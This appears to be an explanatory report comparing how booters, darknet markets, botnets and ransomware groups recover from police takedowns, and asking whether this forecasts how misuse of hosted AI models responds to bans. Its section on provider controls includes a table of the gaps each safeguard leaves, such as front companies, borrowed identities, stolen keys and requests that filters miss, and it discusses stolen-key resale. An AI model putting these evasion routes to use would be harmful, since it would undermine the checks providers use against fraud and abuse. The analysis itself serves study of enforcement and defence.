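# Does the resilience of cybercrime services to takedowns predict how misuse of hosted AI responds to bans and access restrictions?

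## What is a takedown of a criminal service, and what is a ban from a hosted AI model?

A cybercrime service is a business that rents or sells criminal capabilities, such as attacks, malware or stolen access. In a takedown, one of the main police responses, officers seize or disable the service's domains, servers or accounts, with or without arresting anyone. More recently, companies that run AI models have had to deal with customers who use the models for fraud, hacking or other abuse. The companies respond by closing accounts, cancelling access keys, blocking requests and asking for identity documents. Some criminal services have reopened within days of a seizure, which raises the question of whether AI misusers will get around bans just as easily.

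A takedown, though, removes a criminal seller, while a ban usually removes a buyer from a lawful seller that keeps serving everyone else. The person with a reason to rebuild after a takedown is therefore a seller who has lost income, while after a ban it is a customer who has lost a tool.

### How a cybercrime service divides the work

Much of cybercrime relies on specialists. *Towards Automatic Discovery of Cybercrime Supply Chains* (2018) gives the example of a spammer, who without help would have to find mailing lists, send the messages, build and host a shop website, take payments, deliver the goods and deal with customers. The spammer can instead pay a different criminal for each job. The specialists' work is mostly unglamorous, and *Crime is boring* describes the daily running of criminal infrastructure as tedious administration and maintenance.

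One example of such a business is the booter, a website that sells denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, which flood a target with traffic until it fails. Hutchings and Clayton (2016), in *Exploring the provision of online booter services*, trace the name to "booting" a rival player out of an online game. Operators often call it a "stresser", which suggests an innocent test of one's own servers. In their 2014 survey of operators, the cheapest subscriptions cost less than $5 a month and allowed ten-minute attacks on one target at a time, while more expensive ones allowed longer attacks on several targets at once. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Aftermath*, put the price of unlimited use at around $20 a month. Customers need little technical skill. Typical uses include knocking an opponent offline mid-game and disrupting a school's online exam.

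The trade has four roles. The customer pays and picks the target. The operator runs the website, sets the prices and handles complaints. *More Amazon than Mafia* (Musotto and Wall, 2020), a case study of one booter, compares the operator to the owner of a lawful online shop. The operator's suppliers include ordinary companies that register domain names, host websites or process payments, as well as criminals who sell the capacity to attack. Resellers buy that capacity wholesale and offer it under their own brand.

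A single business can fill more than one role. Larger booters sell attacks to smaller ones through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. The booter vDOS sold attacks both to the public and to other booters, several of which seemed to have their own names and customers but to rely on vDOS for all their attacks (The Register, 2016).

The booters in Hutchings and Clayton's survey relied mainly on amplification, in which the booter's server sends small requests to third-party computers and forges the victim's address as the sender. The replies, often 10 to 20 times as large as the requests, then go to the victim. With enough of these third-party computers, one server can overwhelm many victims at once.

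Buying and selling such attacks are crimes in many countries, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. According to Vu and colleagues, police tend to pursue operators rather than buyers because they believe that most users are minors. In the campaign of seizures that began in December 2022, investigators first made test purchases to confirm that a site sold illegal attacks. American hosting companies and domain registrars then suspended the site's domain, which is its address on the internet, and redirected visitors to a page with a police notice. Seizing a domain does not in itself take away the operator's software, attack servers or customer list. Some takedowns go further. When German police closed a booter in April 2024, they also arrested its operators and seized its servers and databases.

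### How a request reaches a hosted model, and where the provider can stop it

A hosted model is an AI model that runs on its provider's or a cloud company's computers and that customers reach through an account or an API. The provider can therefore ban users by withdrawing their access. The maker of an open-weight model cannot do this, because anyone can download the model's files and run them. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) gives an early list of what a provider can do about a dangerous model already in use: restrict particular users, limit how often they can query it, remove capabilities, forbid certain uses, or shut the model down. The paper excludes open models because such restrictions are "largely unenforceable" for them.

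Suppose a security engineer wants to use Claude, a family of AI models made by Anthropic, to check whether a software flaw is exploitable. The engineer opens an account, creates an API key, sends the request and receives an answer. Anthropic can intervene at each of these stages.

At sign-up, the provider can apply a regional block, which refuses customers from certain countries. Some companies had got round Anthropic's block through subsidiaries abroad. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extended the rule to any firm more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in an unsupported region, wherever the firm operates. The provider can also run an identity check. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, an individual must show a physical government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie, and an organisation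 must add its legal name, address and registration number. Anthropic does not check everyone. It may ask for verification when a customer tries to use certain capabilities, during routine platform integrity checks, or as part of other safety and compliance measures.

The engineer's software then needs an API key, a secret string that lets it use the model and links that use to the engineer's account for billing. Anthropic's *API Key Best Practices* compares the key to a credit card number, since anyone who has it can spend the owner's money. Programmers often leak keys by accident when they publish code. GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, scans its public pages for exposed Claude keys and alerts Anthropic, which deactivates them automatically. Cancelling a key is called key revocation, and the owner can also do it by hand. Revocation is the main defence against LLMjacking,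 the use of stolen credentials to run AI models at the victim's expense.

The request then passes through a provider-side filter, an automatic check that blocks certain requests or answers regardless of who sent the request. Anthropic builds its filters from classifiers, which are AI models that each detect a particular kind of violation during the conversation. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes how the system can add instructions that steer the model away from a harmful reply or, in a few cases, stop the reply altogether. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) introduced a softer response, in which flagged requests go to a less capable model and the user is told of the switch. Those classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and illicit distillation, which is the covert mass collection of a model's answers to train a rival model without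 permission. Because these filters act on a request's content, the honest engineer's question about the flaw may trigger them just as a burglar's would.

A provider can get round that difficulty through restricted release, which keeps its most dangerous capabilities out of the general product and gives them only to selected customers. Anthropic's Fable and Mythos, for example, are the same underlying model. *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that everyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations must apply for Mythos. Companies disagree about how widely to grant such access. *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (Axios, 2026) reported that in April 2026 only about 40 organisations were getting an early version of Mythos, while OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was opening its cyber tools to a wider range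 of verified users.

Providers usually do this through trusted access, a scheme that gives sensitive capabilities only to users whose identity and purpose the provider has checked. OpenAI's scheme requires a government ID check, and since September 2026 individual members have also had to log in with a hardware-backed passkey, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Members who do not comply return to ordinary access. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers, only one of which is open to individuals, and Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access it has granted. The engineer could apply there and, once approved, ask about the flaw with fewer interruptions.

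An account ban usually comes later, after the provider has studied a pattern of use. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes how the company's investigators work from automated alerts, tips from partners and public sources, and then close the accounts involved. The company keeps all traffic to its most capable models for 30 days, partly to find attacks spread over many innocuous-looking requests.

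A provider can also withdraw a model from everybody. Anthropic did so in June 2026, when a US export-control directive led it to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5. That is the only measure here that takes the product off the market, as a takedown aims to do. The others leave the product on sale, and each leaves its own way round:

| Measure | What it acts on | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Regional block | The customer's location or ownership | Sign-up through a front in a permitted country |
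| Identity check | The person or firm behind an account | A borrowed or purchased identity |
| Key revocation | One key | Other keys, stolen or not |
| Provider-side filter | The content of a request or answer | Requests that the filter fails to recognise |
| Restricted release | The most sensitive capabilities | The general version of the model |
| Account ban | One account | The owner, who can open or buy another |
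| Suspension of a model | All its users | Other hosted models and open-weight models |

An access reseller is an unauthorised intermediary that sells use of hosted models through fraudulent accounts or stolen keys. It is both an abusive customer of the AI provider and a seller with customers of its own, much like a small booter that relies on a larger one's attack capacity. Closing a reseller's accounts therefore resembles a takedown more than banning a lone fraudster does. The resemblance is limited because the reseller's supplier is a lawful company that wants the trade to stop.

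### Four things that can recover

Resilience means how fast and how fully a service or market regains its activity after an intervention. Speed and extent need separate measurement, and so do four outcomes that people often have in mind when they say that a market "bounced back":

- Service return: the same service opens again, under its old name or a new one.
- Customer return: the people who used it come back to it.
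- Harm return: the total amount of harm, from all sources, climbs back to its earlier level.
- Displacement: the offenders move to another supplier, method or target.

These measures can differ so much that someone could cite correct figures to call the same takedown either a success or a waste of time. In an invented example, five booters have 1,000 customers each, and every customer launches one attack a week, for a total of 5,000 attacks. Police seize the domain of one booter, and its operator reopens at a new address three days later. After two months, 200 of its 1,000 customers have come back, 500 have moved to the four surviving booters and 300 have given up. Another 300 new customers have joined the survivors. Service return is complete and took three days, customer return is 20%, and half of the old customers have moved elsewhere. The weekly total is back to 5,000 attacks.

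Researchers need different data to measure each outcome. Vu and colleagues used domain registrations and announcements on Telegram, the messaging app where many booters talk to their customers, to date the return of services. They estimated the return of customers from web traffic. To measure total harm, they used the booters' own published attack counts, a security company's alerts, and honeypots, which are decoy computers set up to look exploitable. To study movement between booters, they followed visitors from one seized site to the next.

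The outcomes measured after a takedown apply somewhat differently to a ban from a hosted AI model. Suppose a provider bans 100 fraudsters who were using its model to write scam emails. Two months later, 40 have new accounts with the same provider, 40 use another model and 20 have stopped. There is no service return to measure because no service closed. That outcome arises only when the target is a reseller or the provider has suspended a whole model. Customer return is 40%, and displacement is also 40%. If those still active send as many emails as before, the harm is 80% of its old level. At best, the provider could use its own logs to identify the 40 who came back, but those logs hold no record of what the other 60 are doing.

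The question is whether the measured record of takedowns can be used to forecast how misuse of hosted AI will respond to bans and access restrictions, and for which of these outcomes. The answer may well differ by outcome. Forecasting any one outcome requires a reliable measurement from the criminal markets, and the causes behind that measurement must also be present among AI companies' customers.

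## How fast did DDoS-for-hire services recover from police seizures?

DDoS-for-hire services, or booters, are the best-measured case because researchers were already recording the market when police began their largest campaign against it. Many of the seized sites reopened within a day or two, but this speed was a poor guide to how visitor numbers and attacks recovered. Vu and colleagues found that the reopened sites regained only a small part of their visitors, while the worldwide number of attacks recovered within about six weeks.

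### The campaign and the evidence

On 14 December 2022 the FBI seized 49 domains belonging to 48 large booters, about half of those then operating. American prosecutors charged six people, and British police arrested an 18-year-old operator. On 5 May 2023 American authorities seized 13 more domains belonging to 11 booters. Nine of those 11 had lost a domain in December and reopened.

Some of the researchers worked with the police on the campaign. They tested booters every week and ranked them by size, which helped investigators choose targets. In return, they got unusually good data, including logs of 20.7 million requests to the warning pages they hosted on the seized domains. They were therefore evaluating a campaign they had helped to plan, although their findings on attack numbers were not favorable to it.

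The logs cover only seized domains, and only after the seizure. For earlier traffic and traffic to the reopened sites, the researchers used estimates from Similarweb, a web analytics company. These estimates were lower than the traffic recorded in the logs but closely correlated with it (0.81).

The researchers used four sets of attack records from July 2021 to June 2023. Two came from the honeypot networks Hopscotch and AmpPot, which recorded amplification attacks. These attacks use UDP, an internet protocol that makes it easy to forge a sender's address. The third came from the security company Netscout, which supplied its customers' alerts about attacks over UDP and over TCP, the protocol that most websites use. For the fourth, the researchers visited 207 booters every Monday and copied down their published attack totals. They also read 1,704 posts on Hack Forums, a large hacking forum,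 and collected about 34,000 messages from 52 Telegram channels.

### The sites came back, but most visitors did not

After the December seizures, 25 of the 48 booters reopened. Their median time to return was 19 hours, and the mean was 66 because a few took much longer. Both figures exclude the 23 that never returned. Half of all 48 were running again only when the second-slowest of the 25 reopened.

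All 11 booters seized in May reopened, after a median of 42 hours. The return rate after the December seizures was 52%. The increase does not necessarily mean that the market had become more resilient, because most operators who were unwilling to rebuild had already left after December. Nine of the 11 sites seized in May belonged to people who had rebuilt once before. Vu and colleagues suggest that takedowns may drive out only the less committed operators.

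Returning operators made their sites easy for customers to recognise. Of the 25 sites that reopened after the December seizures, 19 kept nearly the same name and changed only the ending, for example from .com to .net. Some operators had bought spare domains in advance, but many bought one only after the seizure. They announced the new address on Telegram, asked customers to register again and added free days to subscriptions. They also seem to have become faster at setting up replacement sites. The median time between registering a new domain and running the site on it fell from eight hours in December to two in May, though there were too few sites to test whether the difference was due to chance.

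Of the 23 operators who did not return, 21 left quietly and two openly gave up, advertising their source code or looking for freelance programming work.

The seized domains drew 20,000 to 25,000 visits a day before December. Two weeks after the seizures, the reopened sites together drew about 5,000 a day. Vu and colleagues put the loss at 80–90%, although these rounded counts imply about 75–80%. The May seizures cut visits to the sites that had reopened after December by another 70%, but this time traffic recovered within two weeks. The researchers take this as a sign that a smaller, more committed group of customers remained. The domains that opened after the May seizures attracted very few visitors.

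The logs only partly show where the missing customers went. About a quarter of the internet addresses that reached the warning pages had tried more than one seized site, so at least some customers knew of several booters and went looking for another. Any visits they made to booters that police had not seized would not appear in the logs.

### What happened to the number of attacks

Attack numbers change for many reasons, and no second internet exists in which police left the booters alone. Researchers therefore use an interrupted time series. They model how a count normally moves with its long-term trend and the time of year, then estimate how far it departs from that pattern after an event. Vu and colleagues fitted a negative binomial regression, a standard model for counts that vary widely, to the weekly number of attacks. In simplified form:

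ln(expected attacks in week *t*) = constant + trend × *t* + month effect + *b* × *D*

*D* equals 1 in the weeks when the seizures are assumed to have had an effect and 0 in other weeks. Because the left-hand side is a logarithm, changing *D* from 0 to 1 multiplies the expected number of attacks by e^*b*, so the percentage change is e^*b* − 1.

For the Hopscotch honeypots, *b* was −0.4991 after the December seizures. Since e^−0.4991 is about 0.61, attacks were about 39% lower than expected from the trend and season. For example, an expected 45,000 attacks in a week would fall to about 27,300. For Netscout's UDP alerts, *b* was −0.1722, a fall of about 16%. The table shows every December 2022 estimate as a percentage, alongside the simple change in the weekly count.

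| Source of the count | Weekly attacks before and after | Simple change | *b* | Modelled change (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch honeypots | 45,000 to 25,000 | −44% | −0.4991 | −39% (−62% to −3%) |
| AmpPot honeypots | 80,000 to 40,000 | −50% | −0.5642 | −43% (−63% to −13%) |
| Netscout, UDP | 100,000 to 70,000 | −30% | −0.1722 | −16% (−26% to −4%) |
| Netscout, TCP | 300,000 to 240,000 | −20% | −0.0098 | −1% (−8% to +6%) |
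| Booters' own totals | 55 million to 45 million | −18% | −0.1378 | −13% (−20% to −5%) |

The paper's abstract reports a fall of 20–40%, which matches neither column exactly. The simple changes range from 18% to 50%. The modelled changes are smaller because the model attributes part of each drop to the trend and the season. The two smallest statistically significant modelled changes, 13% and 16%, are below the abstract's range. The modelled figures are better for forecasting the effect of the seizures alone, although the sources disagree by a factor of three.

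All four sources show only a brief fall in attacks. In the Hopscotch data, attacks stayed low for about six weeks and by February 2023 had passed their earlier level. The six-week figure depends partly on the researchers' choices, because they tried different start and end dates for the effect and kept those that fit best.

The May seizures had no statistically significant effect in any source, but the estimates differ in precision. The Hopscotch estimate is a 27% rise, with an interval from −27% to +121%, which is too wide to show much. The AmpPot estimate is a 33% fall, with an interval from −58% to +9%. Netscout's UDP alerts and the booters' own totals fluctuate much less, and both make a fall of more than about 10% unlikely. The May operation was also much smaller, with 11 booters against 48, so a weaker effect does not by itself mean that booters had learned to withstand seizures.

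### Was it the seizures or Christmas?

Police tend to seize booters just before Christmas because school holidays and gaming bring more attacks. But attack counts often dip around Christmas, so it is hard to tell whether a seizure or the holiday caused a drop.

Vu and colleagues therefore estimated the change at Christmas 2021, when there was no comparable takedown. Converted in the same way, their coefficients give a fall of 37% on Hopscotch and 18% in Netscout's UDP alerts, almost the same as the 39% and 16% after the 2022 seizures. For AmpPot they give a rise of 24%, and for the booters' own totals a fall of 9%, neither statistically significant. All four sources fell significantly at once only in 2022, when Netscout's UDP count also reached its lowest level. This supports the view that the seizures had some effect. But two years of data include only two Christmases, too few to establish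 what a normal one looks like, and the researchers treat their estimate of the seizures' effect as an upper bound.

Each source also has its own faults, and none counts every attack. Honeypots miss attacks that do not use them, and some of the attacks they record have nothing to do with booters. Netscout's customers share only alerts of medium or high severity, so a typical booter attack of five or ten minutes may go uncounted. Booters have a motive to inflate their totals, which are about a thousand times as large as the Hopscotch counts. The short-lived fall in December 2022 is credible because sources with such different faults all recorded it.

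### How attacks recovered while the reopened sites stayed small

The reopened booters permanently lost most of their visitors, yet attacks had returned to their usual level by February. Other suppliers must have replaced many of the lost attacks, unless the remaining customers became far more active.

Two large booters survived both waves. They accounted for more than half of all self-reported attacks, so even if every seized booter had closed permanently, those attacks would have fallen by less than half. The survivors may be the two booters that investigators had left out, one because test attacks failed and the other because its domains and hosting were outside the United States. They did not take over the seized sites' business. After December they kept growing at about their earlier rate, and the recovery in self-reported attacks came from new, smaller booters, none of which won a large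 market share.

Website visits are also an imperfect measure of attacks, because customers can order attacks through chat commands or an API without opening the website. In the logs of the seized domains, one API key accounted for surges of several hundred requests a day, repeatedly ordering three-hour attacks on a few targets months after the site was taken down. Vu and colleagues think its owner was probably a reseller whose software had not detected the closure. If a small number of heavy users launch most attacks, attacks will recover once those users find another supplier, even if the booter has lost four-fifths of its visitors. Some users may also have switched to methods that the honeypots do not record, but that cannot explain why the honeypot counts recovered.

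Vu and colleagues conclude that demand outlasted the supply that police removed.

### The 2018 seizures lasted longer with fewer domains

The earlier campaign most like this one began on 19 December 2018, when the FBI seized 15 booter domains and announced three arrests. *Booting the Booters*, a 2019 study by Collier, Thomas and colleagues, found that this took seven working booters offline. They ran the same kind of regression on earlier Hopscotch data and estimated *b* at −0.393, a fall of about 32%, for ten weeks. Vu and colleagues say the 2018 recovery took about as long as the six weeks they found in their own study, which is shorter than the original ten-week estimate.

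Police seized more than three times as many domains in December 2022 as in 2018, but the effect did not last longer, probably because they closed a smaller share of the market. In 2018 the FBI shut two of the three dominant booters, while in 2022 the two largest survived. After the 2018 seizures, the remaining large booter ended up with about 60% of self-reported attacks. Growth resumed only in March 2019, when one of the closed booters returned under a similar name.

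Kopp, Santanna and colleagues (2019), in *DDoS Hide & Seek*, studied the same seizures and reached a more pessimistic conclusion. Before the operation, they had bought attacks on their own equipment from four booters to learn what such traffic looks like. They then examined traffic at two internet providers and a major exchange, where networks connect to one another. Requests to the computers that amplify attacks fell sharply. At the exchange, daily traffic to one type, memcached servers, dropped to 22.5% of its earlier average over 30 days. But the traffic those computers sent on to victims did not fall significantly, and neither did the number of systems under attack. One booter was among the million most visited websites again three days after losing its domain. Its operator had registered the replacement domain six months before the seizure, and old customers' logins still worked.

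The two studies partly measured different things. Kopp and colleagues compared the 30 or 40 days before the seizures with the same number of days afterwards and did not adjust for the season. Collier and colleagues point out that if attacks would otherwise have risen over the holidays, an unchanged count could hide a real reduction. Kopp and colleagues' count of victims also covered only large attacks using NTP, a protocol for setting computer clocks, whereas Collier and colleagues saw most of the decline in attacks using two other protocols, LDAP and DNS. The 32% estimate is therefore the better guide to the number of attacks, but it does not show that the largest attacks became rarer.

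Collier and colleagues compared several other events from 2016 to 2019. Attacks fell by 21% for three weeks after the April 2018 takedown of Webstresser, then the largest booter. Attacks on the Netherlands more than doubled in the same period, probably in revenge against the Dutch police, who had led the operation. A private decision had a longer effect. In October 2016 the owner of Hack Forums closed the section where booters advertised, and attacks fell by about 30% for 13 weeks.

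These comparisons need some caution because the researchers first looked for periods when attacks fell below the modelled trend and then matched them to known events, which could credit an event with a dip that had another cause. Differences between countries are some evidence that the seizures did cause the dips. For example, the 2018 seizures had no significant effect on attacks against France, which has its own French-language booters.

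### Warning adverts and decoy sites

Police have also tried to discourage customers directly. From late December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA) bought Google adverts that appeared when people in the UK searched for booters. The adverts warned that denial-of-service attacks are illegal. According to Vu and colleagues, the campaign cost only a few thousand pounds.

The adverts ran in the UK but not in the United States, which gave Collier and colleagues a comparison they lacked for the seizures. They set attacks in both countries to 100 in June 2016 and compared the slopes of the trend lines. During 2017 the slope was 3.2 for the UK and 5.3 for the US. While the adverts ran, the US slope rose to 6.8 and the UK slope fell to −0.1. UK attacks stopped growing for about six months, and growth resumed in August 2018, after the adverts had ended. The researchers think the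 adverts mainly kept newcomers out of the market, since experienced customers have little reason to search for a booter.

This is better evidence of cause than a before-and-after comparison, but it rests on one pair of countries and assumes that people mostly attack targets in their own country. On 19 December 2017, a British court sentenced a man linked to the booter vDOS, and UK attacks were about 20% below trend for the next three weeks. The sentencing may have contributed at the start, but a three-week effect cannot explain six flat months. Vu and colleagues report that similar adverts later run by police elsewhere in Europe had mixed short-term results.

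In the 2022 campaign, the NCA also ran decoy websites that looked like working booters. Visitors who tried to register received a warning, and officers visited a few of them in person. The decoys attracted 7,001 visits over two months. On their busiest day, 30 December, they drew about a third as many visits as the seized and reopened booters combined, but interest faded after about a week. The NCA revealed the scheme in March 2023.

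The decoys were meant to make customers distrust every booter, according to *Taking Down Booters*, a post on the security research blog Light Blue Touchpaper. Attitudes appear to have changed. Weekly messages on the seized booters' Telegram channels fell from about 1,000 to 300 over two months, and Hack Forums users became less likely to describe booters as legal or ignored by police. But the seizures, arrests and decoys came at nearly the same time, so nobody can tell how much each contributed, and any change in attitudes did not keep attacks down beyond six weeks.

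### Seizures since 2024

Police have continued the campaign under the name Operation PowerOFF. In December 2024, American officials seized 27 domains and charged two people, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *2 Defendants Charged in U.S. Courts as Part of Global Crackdown*. The department announced nine more domain seizures in May 2025.

A larger operation in April 2026 focused more on customers. CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the EU's institutions, reported that police in 21 countries took down 53 domains, arrested four people and sent more than 75,000 warnings to identified users. The seized databases held over 3 million user accounts, according to *Operation PowerOFF* (Paganini, 2026). Warnings on that scale could in principle reach both existing customers and people who had only registered, whereas the British adverts reached only people who were searching. There appears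 to be no published estimate of how the number of attacks changed afterwards. Counts of domains, arrests and warnings measure police activity, which can leave the number of attacks largely unchanged, as the May 2023 seizures did.

In September 2026 the Justice Department seized NightmareStresser, which advertised itself as the longest-running DDoS-for-hire service. Greig (2026), in *DOJ takes down NightmareStresser DDoS platform*, reported that the department had already seized one of its domains in 2022. The service was still operating nearly four years later, and security researchers said it had more than 550,000 users. It is an extreme example, because services that shut down after 2022 could not be among those seized in 2026.

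## Do other criminal markets recover in the same way?

Total activity has also recovered in most other criminal markets that researchers have measured, though the closed service often did not come back. When a darknet drug market closes, its users usually move to a rival within days. Ransomware groups seem less resilient than booters. In one count, seven of 17 groups stopped after an intervention, and LockBit, once the largest, came back with a much smaller share of the trade.

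### Darknet drug markets

A darknet market is a website, reached through anonymity software such as Tor, where independent sellers offer illegal goods, mainly drugs. It typically holds each buyer's payment until the goods arrive and publishes reviews of sellers. Both buyers and sellers are its customers.

The first modern darknet market, Silk Road, opened in 2011 and was selling about $300,000 of goods a day by early 2013. The FBI closed it that October and arrested its operator, Ross Ulbricht. Many sellers moved to two smaller rivals, and a market called Silk Road 2.0 opened within weeks. By late January 2014, total sales were well above their level before the closure. *Lost in the Dream?* (van Wegberg and Verburgh, 2018) reviews earlier takedowns and describes this as the typical result, with users moving to other markets and continuing to trade.

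Markets also close when their operators disappear with the money customers have deposited, which is known as an exit scam. In 2013 the administrator of Sheep Marketplace, one of the two rivals that had taken in Silk Road's sellers, vanished with $100 million. In *Collective Dynamics of Dark Web Marketplaces*, ElBahrawy, Alessandretti and colleagues (2019) studied 24 closures between 2011 and 2019, including nine police raids, 12 exit scams and three voluntary closures. They used Bitcoin's public record of payments. Chainalysis, a company that employed some of the researchers, had grouped the payment addresses that probably belonged to the same user and identified those belonging to markets.

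Total trade dropped after each closure and recovered within nine days on average, with a median of three. Five days after a closure, the number of regular users trading on another market was 85% of the number expected without the closure. In the first week, one market received an average of 66% of the users who moved, and it was usually the market with the highest sales.

The users who moved had also been far more active than those who dropped out. Their median trade was $3,883, compared with $387 for the others. A closure could therefore drive away many small customers without greatly reducing total sales, and the same may be true of booters.

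The nine-day average is only a rough guide to the effect of police action. It combines raids with exit scams, after which users have no police investigation to fear. The researchers also dated each recovery by comparing short-term and longer-term moving averages of sales, a method that is good at detecting when a fall has ended but does not necessarily show that sales have regained their old level. A trader who switched to an unconnected Bitcoin wallet after a raid would also look like one person leaving and another arriving.

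### When police ran the market

In 2017 police tried to make it dangerous for users to move to another market. Dutch officers secretly took control of a market called Hansa, whose administrators had been arrested. They ran the site from copied servers and switched off the encryption that protected users' messages. In early July the FBI seized AlphaBay, a much larger market, without announcing it. Many AlphaBay users moved to Hansa, which the police still controlled.

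The Dutch police controlled Hansa for 27 days. IDPC's *Crypto-market enforcement* (2018) reports that they monitored about 1,000 transactions a day and collected 10,000 postal addresses. It also cites the FBI's estimate that AlphaBay had more than 200,000 customers and 40,000 sellers. On 20 July the two forces announced their operations, and Hansa closed for good.

Van Wegberg and Verburgh looked for the displaced sellers on Dream Market, which became the largest market after the operation. New registrations on its forum rose from about 20 a day to more than 60. The researchers searched other markets for earlier accounts belonging to the 220 sellers who registered in July and August, matching usernames and PGP keys. Sellers publish these keys so that buyers can encrypt messages to them and check that they are dealing with the same person as before.

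The paper traces 131 of the 220 sellers to AlphaBay, Hansa or both. Only 2% of the 220 came from Hansa alone, and 8% came from both. The paper's text gives 40% as coming from AlphaBay alone, but the count of 131 fits only if about half did and the 40% were sellers with no traceable past. Two-thirds of the traceable sellers had kept both their username and their key.

The timing suggests that the two closures had different effects. Traceable AlphaBay sellers arrived soon after the first closure. From about 22 July, just after the Hansa announcement, arrivals from Hansa stalled while the number of sellers with no traceable history kept growing. Van Wegberg and Verburgh infer that many Hansa sellers abandoned their old identities because they feared that police had recorded them. A seller who does this loses all their reviews and regular customers, so moving damages their business even though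 a new market is available.

This is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. Hansa was a small market, so few sellers would be expected to arrive from it anyway. Some of the untraceable sellers were probably real newcomers, who would look exactly like sellers who had successfully changed identity. The study does not report how many untraceable sellers joined in an ordinary month. A few sellers did give themselves away, for example by registering a new key with an old email address, so at least some were trying to start again. The data end about six weeks after Hansa closed, so they cannot show whether the sellers rebuilt their reputations later.

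### Malware, botnets and criminal hosting

A botnet is a network of infected computers that a criminal controls remotely and may rent to others. Operators have to keep infecting computers to maintain it, so one way to measure a takedown's effect is to count how often computers download the malware afterwards.

*Marked for Disruption* (Ife, Shen and colleagues, 2021) did this for three operations that police targeted in late 2015. The data came from 12 million users of Symantec's security software, sampled one day a week for a year. All three were still active at the end of the year, but they had reacted very differently.

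Dridex was malware that stole banking passwords. From October to December 2015, police used a DNS sinkhole to redirect traffic meant for its control servers to their own machines. The network that delivered Dridex grew throughout those 60 days and kept growing until the end of February, using servers in as many as 35 countries. It then shrank for reasons the researchers could not determine. They suggest that the operators may have expanded in retaliation or in anticipation of losses. A simpler possibility is that police blocked the servers that controlled infected computers while other servers kept spreading the malware.

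In December 2015, police used a sinkhole and seizures against Dorkbot, a worm that spread through USB drives, instant messages and other routes. The number of servers delivering it fell sharply but briefly, and downloads hardly changed. Dorkbot's activity was so erratic before and after the operation that the brief fall may have been a coincidence.

Upatre declined the most. It mainly installed other malware, including the banking trojan Dyre. In November 2015 Russian authorities arrested Dyre's operators in Moscow and seized equipment. Upatre's network and downloads fell rapidly over about six weeks. The following April it switched from abusing ordinary email services to using large numbers of newly generated Russian web addresses. The arrests did not target Upatre, so it is uncertain whether they caused its decline, though Dyre depended heavily on Upatre.

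Three cases are too few to establish which tactic works best, but Edwards and colleagues found a similar pattern in a larger study, which Ife and colleagues summarise. They modelled how much spam came from each internet provider before and after a series of botnet takedowns. Most effects had largely disappeared after six weeks, which is about how long the fall in DDoS attacks lasted after the 2022 booter seizures. The effects lasted longest when police had physically seized equipment. Edwards and colleagues also found that a takedown in one region sometimes reduced spam in others and sometimes increased it.

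Botnet operators need somewhere to host their control servers, and a few hosting companies have been willing to ignore complaints about them. McColo, an American company, hosted control servers for several large spam botnets until November 2008, when the networks that connected it to the internet cut it off. Ife and colleagues report that Richard Clayton found a significant fall in spam afterwards in the email records of a medium-sized British internet provider. But some of the provider's methods for detecting spam also became less effective, so the fall in spam sent may have overstated the benefit to recipients.

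### Ransomware groups

Ransomware attackers encrypt a victim's files and demand payment to restore them. Most large groups also steal the files and threaten to publish them. If the victim refuses to pay, the group usually posts the victim's name on a public leak site. Researchers use these sites to keep a running count of victims, but the count leaves out many who paid.

Meurs, Hoheisel and colleagues, in *What To Do Against Ransomware?*, used leak sites to follow 134 groups and 12,250 victims from February 2020 to March 2024. They listed 29 interventions, including arrests, sanctions, frozen cryptocurrency, seized leak sites and the release of free decryption tools. Seventeen of the groups had an active leak site when an intervention took place. Eight continued, seven stopped and two reappeared under a new name. The groups that continued usually had fewer victims than before.

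Groups stopped most often after the seizure of a leak site. But nine of the 13 police officers, prosecutors and security specialists interviewed beforehand had expected such a seizure to be mainly symbolic, since a group can set up another site.

Some of the seven groups would probably have stopped anyway. Meurs and colleagues cite an estimate that the average ransomware strain lasted only 70 days in 2022. But police had chosen groups with many victims and long-running sites, which had already outlived most others. Meurs and colleagues also could not track the people behind a group, so a group counts as having stopped even if its members join a competitor and keep attacking companies.

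Meurs found something similar in later doctoral research, after four years working inside Dutch police cyber teams. Police disrupted about half of the groups they targeted, and the rest usually carried on at a smaller scale, according to Computer Weekly's *Dutch police disrupt half of ransomware operations, finds embedded PHD student*.

### LockBit after February 2024

LockBit was a ransomware service whose administrator wrote the software and ran the website. Its customers, called affiliates, broke into companies and negotiated the ransoms. They kept 80% of each payment and gave LockBit the rest. Before its takedown, LockBit accounted for 20–30% of all victims named on leak sites, according to Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware* (2026).

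In February 2024 police forces carried out Operation Cronos against the ransomware group LockBit. They took 34 servers, 14,000 accounts, 200 cryptocurrency accounts and 1,000 decryption keys, according to *From Lamborghinis to Ladas* by Gray, Manatova and colleagues. The police also arrested two affiliates and used LockBit's own leak site to publish what they had learned. In May 2024 they named the administrator as Dmitry Khoroshev, a Russian, and the authorities imposed sanctions and offered a $10 million reward for his capture.

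LockBit remained visibly active, but it had recycled some of its posts or borrowed them from other groups. In December 2024 it dropped its earlier vetting and opened a simplified control panel to anyone who paid a $777 registration fee. An unknown intruder leaked the panel's database in May 2025. The database gives an unusually direct view of how a criminal service performed after a takedown. Gray and colleagues checked it against Bitcoin payments, the leak site and police disclosures.

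Over about four months, 75 affiliates registered and 54 of them created ransomware. They attacked 118 organisations that the researchers considered genuine victims, and 18 paid. The payments came to $2.46 million, of which one victim paid $2.1 million.

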